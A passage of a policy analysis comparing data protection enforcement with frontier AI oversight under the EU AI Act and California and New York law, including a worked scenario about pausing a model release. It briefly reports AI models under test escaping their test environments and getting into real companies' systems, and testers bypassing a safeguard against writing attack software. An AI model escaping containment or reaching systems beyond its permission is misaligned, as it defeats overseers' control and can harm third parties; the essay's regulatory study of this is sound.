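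New York has partly limited duplication. Its new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. But the state still has two enforcers of its own, the office and the Attorney General.

Where several authorities remain, the law should settle in advance who keeps a case when a company moves. One possible rule is that the first authority finishes any case in which it has already sent formal charges. This rule would have narrowly saved the Garante's decision, because the charges went out 20 days before the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment. But it might also encourage authorities to rush out charges to keep a case. The opposite rule, that the case always moves to the new authority, is acceptable only if that authority has to decide within a fixed time. The DPC had no such deadline.

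### Precise rules or broad standards

The legitimate interests test is a standard in Kaplow's sense. It was flexible enough to cover chatbots, social-media posts and AI agents without an amendment, but it left companies unsure how it would apply to them.

Frontier AI laws also rely on standards. The EU code requires risk management that is "state-of-the-art" and risks that are "acceptable", and Samwald and colleagues advise reading it by its purpose because AI develops quickly. New York's governor complained that the first RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature responded by aligning the law with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now require identical frameworks and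 transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk unusually concretely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer chooses what its own framework promises, and the state punishes it for breaking that promise. A company that writes "we will delay release if a model can do X" gives the state a rule to enforce against it, while one that writes "we will take appropriate measures" risks very little. If fines become common, lawyers will presumably prefer the vaguer sentence, so an enforcer needs some way to reject a framework that commits the company to nothing.

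One argument for wide discretion is that legislators cannot foresee every problem. In early 2023 none could have written a sensible rule about agents that read other people's messages, and by December 2026 the DPC had to deal with several such agents. A body with a small staff also needs the freedom to ignore trivial faults and concentrate on dangerous ones. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the law required it to pursue every late document, it could spend the year on paperwork.

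Supporters of precise statutory text can point to the same record. It was hard to predict whether the ICO, the DPC or the Garante would act on a given plan, and companies that asked early had better information than those that could not get a meeting. A precise duty is also harder for a minister or lobbyist to talk an official out of enforcing, because everyone can see the breach. It also lets companies prepare. If the law fixes a reporting deadline, for example, they don't have to guess whether the regulator will object.

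Unforeseen technology is a reason to keep the safety duty broad, but regulators seem to gain little from vague rules on who has jurisdiction, how long a company has to answer, or what happens to an order on appeal. Vague procedural rules did damage in the OpenAI case, where a dispute over which authority had jurisdiction left the launch of ChatGPT without a ruling.

### Deadlines and duties to decide

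Data protection authorities have moved faster through stages with deadlines than through those without. The EDPB had to give its opinion on AI models within a set period and took about three and a half months. The DPC's inquiry into Grok's training has no deadline and has been open for almost 20 months.

The time limits in the Commission's procedural rules do more to protect companies than to speed up the Commission. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission has no deadline for deciding a case.

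However, an invitation to talks also restarts the five-year period, so a company can't let the period run out by negotiating. This removes some of the incentive to stall that Ayres and Braithwaite describe.

A deadline for the first substantive step is more realistic than a deadline for the final decision. The DPC already has a growing backlog, and a duty to finish each case within six months would mean either far more staff or far more superficial decisions. Rushed decisions are also easier to overturn. A body that learns of a serious incident could instead have, for instance, 15 days to close the matter, ask for changes or open a case, and would have to record its choice and the reasons. This would have exposed the long silences in the Irish and Italian files without forcing a premature verdict.

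The law can also impose a duty on the company, but someone has to enforce it. According to Soares, Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act about models that escaped their test environment in May 2026 and interacted with the software service RubyGems. If the AI Office lets companies miss reports without consequence, they will take later deadlines less seriously.

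### Distance from growth targets and from the industry

There is little evidence that growth targets weakened a data protection authority, because the British ministers' letters came after the ICO had let Meta resume. But an oversight body that must report only the growth it enabled will, over time, find it easier to defend a quick approval than a justified delay.

Every frontier AI enforcer has close ties to government. The UK institute is part of a ministry. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that it works to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth", in an answer that also described its work on risk. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the code's first stated objectives include improving the internal market and supporting innovation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office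 needs political backing as well as money and expertise, which suggests that it is not fully independent.

Independence alone does not guarantee good conduct. Italy's parliament elects the Garante's board, and the authority has still come under criminal investigation. Complete separation from industry would also exclude most of the people who understand frontier models.

Rules on conflicts of interest are a more practical safeguard than separation. When the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model, its procedural rules require it to consider whether they have had a contract with the model's provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. An oversight body could apply a similar rule to senior officials, for example by barring them from decisions about a former employer for two years.

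### A model two weeks from release

An invented case shows how much depends on an oversight body's powers. A developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion notifies the body of a new model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 14. On day 8, the body's testers find a simple way around the safeguard meant to stop the model from writing working attack software. Repairing the safeguard will take 30 days, and the delay would cost the developer $20 million.

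| | Advice only | Fines only | Pause power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | If the developer agrees | If the law requires it | By order |
| Day 8 | Testers recommend waiting | Testers warn of a possible fine | Testers warn of an order |
| Day 10 | Developer decides | Developer weighs the fine against the delay | Developer offers commitments or refuses |
| Day 14 | Release, unless the developer chooses to wait | Release, unless the likely fine exceeds $20 million | Limited release under binding commitments, or none |
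| If the developer was wrong to go ahead | The body informs ministers and warns others | A case follows, perhaps for years | The question does not arise in that jurisdiction |

If the body can only advise, the developer decides whether to act on the advice. LinkedIn and OpenAI accepted the DPC's recommendations, and many developers would probably do the same here, because they will need the testers' goodwill for the next model. But the DPC could also have gone to court. X refused the DPC's request, and a body that could only advise would have had to stop there. The advice would still have some value, since the government would know about the weakness and could warn hospitals or banks.

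A body that can only issue fines has to prove a violation afterwards. Under a Californian-style law, the most likely charge is that the developer broke its own framework. One such violation costs at most $1 million, while waiting costs $20 million, so a developer that cared only about money would release the model even if it were certain to be fined. If the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $300 million, waiting becomes cheaper once the chance of paying the maximum exceeds about 7%. The Garante's main fine on OpenAI was just under a quarter of the maximum. If the developer expected a fine at that level, the chance of paying it would have to exceed about 27% for waiting to be cheaper.

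The body with a pause power can act before day 14, and the threat of a pause may be enough to change the developer's plans. On day 10 the developer might offer to release the model only to vetted customers until it has repaired the safeguard, and the body could make that offer binding. If the developer refuses to limit the release, the body orders a delay.

The order needs a legal basis, though, and the broad standard helps provide one. Under a duty to reduce systemic risk, the body can argue that releasing a model with a known flaw in its safeguards is on its face an infringement. If the law required only complete documents, the body would have no ground for an order against a developer that had them.

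The body may also be wrong about the trick. If the attack software doesn't work outside a laboratory, the delay wastes $20 million. The pause may still have been sensible, depending on the odds and the stakes. If the harm in question is $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophe, a 2% chance of preventing it is enough to justify the cost. If the harm is $40 million, the chance needs to be at least 50%. Data protection authorities have rarely had to make this calculation, because problems such as a badly worded privacy notice don't cause $1 billion in harm.

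The pause would cover only one market. If the developer released the same model in other countries on day 14, attackers could use it from there, and the pause would mainly have protected local customers from a faulty product. That benefit is real but smaller than the table suggests.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Data protection authorities supervise hundreds of thousands of organisations, while frontier AI laws cover a few dozen at most. The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to the bulletin that Soares cites. With so few companies, the same officials and managers will deal with each other constantly, which helps them understand each other but makes regulatory capture more likely. Each decision about one company also affects an identifiable competitor.

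The harms differ as well. A company can correct a notice, delete a dataset or pay compensation, and most of the remedies the three authorities used assume that something can be put right. The harm from a large attack carried out with a model's help cannot be. This weakens any lesson the data protection record offers about fines and strengthens the lesson about acting early. It may also weaken the case for patient negotiation, since the month of talks with Meta in 2024 did little harm when nothing was yet running.

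Anyone can read a developer's privacy notice, but only the developer has the evidence of how its model behaved during training. The ICO had to issue a formal notice to get even one complete document from Snap. The Commission has given itself broader powers. It can demand access up to the level of the provider's own employees, including source code and model weights, and can require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the testers did. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that only governments can run some national security tests, because the tests need sensitive knowledge. Whether an oversight body can use powers like the Commission's depends on its staff.

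Data protection law reaches further than the AI Act over models used internally before launch. It applies from the moment a company processes personal data, which is why the DPC could stop X from training Grok. The AI Act is a product law, built around placing products on the market. The Commission maintains that a provider's duties run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement, but Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that opinion is still divided on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer has not finished testing. The Soares article also describes how, by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported that models under test had got into real companies' systems.

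The Commission's reading is sensible for the duty to assess risk, which the code also applies throughout a model's lifecycle. The powers are harder to read that way. "Withdraw" and "recall" presuppose a model that someone has released, and so does an order to keep a model off the market, which would leave the developer free to keep using it internally. California's law covers internal use more directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model, and large developers must send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, as CalMatters explains. But California has no power to act on a worrying summary beyond the law's modest penalties.

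Data protection authorities also receive complaints from the public. noyb's complaints in 11 countries helped to produce Meta's pause, because millions of people could see that their posts were involved. Nobody outside a laboratory can see that a model has misbehaved in testing. Employees are the nearest substitute for public complainants, so whistleblower protection matters more for frontier AI than it did for the GDPR. The AI Office has opened separate tools for whistleblowers and complaints. California prohibits developers from silencing covered employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities endanger the public, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

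### Evaluators whom the developers let in

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access that no authority had ordered. This access resembles supervision engagement, because the company decides whom to admit and on what terms. But unlike the DPC, which could have gone to court, the evaluators cannot make a developer change anything.

Both companies have signed the EU code, which commits them to use qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer is exempt if it has already shown that a model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code also specifies a good deal of technical access, including to a model's written reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. The AI Office can check whether signatories have kept these commitments, but a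 developer that grants access voluntarily is not accountable to any regulator for the terms.

The Commission's conflict rules may make it harder to appoint the people who know frontier models best. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must weigh relationships such as a current contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, even if the expert would be testing another company's model. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an evaluator, but few organisations can do this work, so the Commission may have a narrow choice of experts.
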